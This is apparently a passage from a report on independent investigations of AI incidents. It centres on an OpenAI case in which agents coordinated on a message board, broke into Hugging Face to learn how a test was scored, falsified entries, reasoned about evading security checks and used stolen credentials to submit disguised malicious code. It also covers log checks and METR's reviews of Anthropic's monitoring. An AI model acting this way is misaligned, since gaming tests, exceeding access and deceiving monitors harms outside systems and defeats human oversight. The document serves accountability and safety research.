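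The larger set of transcripts changed the investigators' understanding of the incident. "PHASEONE", a term in many messages, was part of an agent's name, not a stage in a project as they had thought. That agent had issued about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. With only 285 transcripts, the investigators had been unsure how sophisticated the agents' coordination was and whether a name always referred to the same agent. With the larger set, they could trace nearly any message to its writer and reconstruct how large projects had developed. They also found that about 7% of the transcripts contained entries that agents had falsified, which their first scan for deception had missed.

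The investigators also found from the logs that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored so that they could fool the scoring system. This corrected a common account of the motive. In July, The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* had described the attack as an attempt to steal test solutions, in line with what OpenAI had reported. An AI analysis of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour identified learning about the scoring as the main motive for around 60%, and finding solutions or other agents' records for roughly 30%. The investigators did not check these labels in detail, and the two motives overlap. The logs also included the agents' reasoning, which Hugging Face's records of the attack could not have supplied. It showed that many agents recognised the attack was outside their task, and that one decided not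 to take part.

Preparing records for outsiders can also expose gaps in a company's own search for incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company scanned about 141,000 transcripts and then disclosed three cases in which its models had entered real outside systems during tests. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, Anthropic found a set that the scan had missed. It contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. If it had deleted transcripts after six months, it would have lost the evidence of the January incident.

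### Checking what was still missing

On their third visit to OpenAI, the investigators repeated the coverage test on the larger set. They drew 100 random messages from the board, leaving out pieces of files, and had AI agents search every transcript for the action that produced each message.

| Result | Messages |
|---|---|
| Found the agent and the exact action | 93 |
| Found the agent but not the exact action | 6 |
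| Did not find the agent | 1 |

The investigators concluded that the agents in their transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of activity on the board. They estimated that the transcripts recorded only a little over 90% of the activity, because system resets had erased parts of some transcripts and others ended too early. Given sampling error alone, the agents' share could be slightly below 95%, and the share of messages with a traceable action could be anywhere from about 86% to 97%. Even with this uncertainty, the check is far better than a company's assurance that it has handed over everything.

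This is a version of the two-list comparison used for ad repositories. Its main weakness is that both lists came from OpenAI and depended on the same message board, so an agent that attacked Hugging Face without using the board would appear on neither. Agents also communicated elsewhere. OpenAI estimated that the main board held at least 95% of the unauthorised messages sent through the system that hosted it, but the investigators did not check this figure carefully.

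The board might also have been altered before OpenAI copied it on 20 July, because agents had already gained administrator access to the system where it was stored. The investigators saw agents try to delete messages and fail, and thought it unlikely that anything important had changed. A tamper-evident log would have let them check this more reliably.

Hugging Face's records would allow a more independent check, because OpenAI could not influence which actions were on the list. According to The Decoder, the company's forensic analysis found about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days. Investigators could pick 300 of these at random and look for each one in OpenAI's transcripts. The sample would include attacks by agents that had never used the board.

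To reconstruct the order of events, the investigators had to estimate when each action happened, because the transcripts had only approximate start and end times. They looked for moments when an agent had seen the current time and estimated the times in between. In about 139,000 tests against known times, the median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes. However, the worst estimate was off by about nine hours, and the tests provided little evidence about accuracy in stretches of a transcript with few known times. Investigators would not have needed these estimates if the logs had included a timestamp for every action.

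### Using AI to read the logs

Many of the transcripts contained millions of tokens, far too many for three people to read in six days, so the investigators gave most of the work to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. They estimate they used about $400,000 in credits, or around $300 per transcript. OpenAI raised their rate limit from 40 million tokens a minute to 400 million by the third visit. Few universities or newsrooms could pay for an analysis like this, so outside investigators need a budget for reading agent logs as well as access to them.

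The AI agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis and made serious mistakes. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to accept the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code with a harmless-sounding description, and the AI's account did not make clear that this was deceptive. Wijk and colleagues think a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, but they say that without AI they could not have done a similar investigation in the time they had.

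The investigators also faced a conflict of interest. They were using GPT-5.6 Sol to report on misconduct, but other copies of the same model made up about 5% of the agents in the incident. They did not catch it lying, but were not confident that they would have noticed. Rerunning the most important searches with another developer's model, inside the same secure setting, would be a sensible precaution.

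The errors matter most for findings that something rarely or never happened. For example, a search for agents that had considered alerting a human returned ten results, three to six of which were genuine. None of those agents had tried to alert anyone. As with the manipulation classifier, missed cases are much harder to find than false alarms.

Concealment bears on whether California's law required a report. Agents often reasoned about evading automated security checks, but the searches found only rare and weak signs that they wanted to hide from people. This is useful evidence, but it does not rule out a few clear cases of deception.

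### An excellent precedent?

Wijk and colleagues call the exercise an "excellent precedent" for independent investigations. While its own investigation was still under way, OpenAI gave them more than a thousand transcripts that it said were unredacted, let them question nine researchers in some depth, and twice invited them back to improve incomplete work.

Critics have objected that OpenAI imposed restrictive terms and then took credit for an independent investigation. They would prefer investigators to have powers closer to those of the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes. Nearly all the investigation's data came from the week of 7 to 13 July, but the events lasted at least seven weeks. Agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May, and their intrusion into OpenAI's own systems continued until at least 19 July.

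OpenAI set a good precedent with the data it provided but a poor one with its terms. If it had not invited the investigators to return in mid-August, the public report would have been based on about 30% of the relevant activity. The investigators' best protection was probably their freedom to say how incomplete the data was, which gave OpenAI a reason to supply more. A company less interested in a credible report could have left the data incomplete.

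METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and Wijk and colleagues worried that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators. They say this affected some judgement calls during drafting and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions. Crash investigators with legal powers have less reason to worry about losing access to airlines.

### What a full investigation would need

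METR had published a list of its requirements before the work began. The table compares that list, as The Decoder summarises it, with what the three investigators received.

| What METR wants | What the investigators had |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved and reproduce the behaviour | No access to the main model, which accounted for about 95% of the agents |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct the incident | About 1,300 transcripts, with a bit over 90% of the activity on the main board |
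| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| AI searches of training data for similar behaviour | No, because the origins of the behaviour were out of scope |
| Experiments that remove parts of the training data, for more thorough investigations | No, for the same reason |

The most serious limitation was that the investigators could not use the main model, so they could not rerun the agents without the message board to see how often the agents would still have attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident and that its own researchers could not use it either. Restricting access to a dangerous model is sensible, but OpenAI should preserve it and allow supervised reruns in an isolated setting.

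METR also wanted investigators to ask whether agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, how training had produced the behaviour, and whether the planned fixes would address the cause. The agreement with OpenAI excluded these questions, as well as whether the break-in was part of a wider pattern. That last exclusion is hard to justify, because in May METR had documented 44 incidents in which agents from leading developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

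METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months and that a narrower one can provide basic facts sooner. The August report works well as a first stage, but outsiders cannot tell from it whether OpenAI has fixed the problem.

### When the evidence stays private

Access to private evidence can also change an outsider's view of a company's safety claims. In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that there was little risk of its models causing a catastrophe by pursuing aims that nobody had given them. They had the internal version of Anthropic's August report, but not the logs behind it. They agreed that the risk was low in July, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. But examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think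 that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Someone who read only the public report would therefore probably have overrated the monitoring. Outsiders can now correct for that, but they still can't examine the examples and decide whether METR was right. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it. According to Jurkovic and colleagues, it made no redactions, and its feedback did not change their conclusions.

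METR had better access for a second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. Anthropic shared extensive internal data as well as the private report. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in July, but thought the models might already have crossed an early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic could still redact non-public information, but METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material.

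Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that a METR team was starting to receive access similar to an employee's. Anthropic argues that it can't publish everything because some information would help malicious users or reveal commercial secrets, so evaluators should study that information and publish their evidence and conclusions. It has also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which AI companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

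This is a reasonable way to protect secrets, but it leaves the public relying on a few experts the company has let in. In a personal essay, *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Cotra, one of the three investigators at OpenAI, argues that the field can't develop safety standards if it has to rely on opaque judgement. There are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control, so other experts need to see enough of the evidence to be able to disagree with the investigators.

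After a serious incident, independent investigators should therefore choose the period and the search method, check the logs' coverage against records the company does not control, and be able to rerun the models. A regulator should settle disputes over redactions, and a second team should be able to examine the same evidence. None of the laws described above requires an investigation on these terms. GovAI has proposed compulsory independent investigations, and METR has proposed access to models, transcripts, staff and training data. The recommendations to check coverage against outside records, have a regulator settle disputes and give a second team access are inferences from the work at OpenAI and Anthropic.
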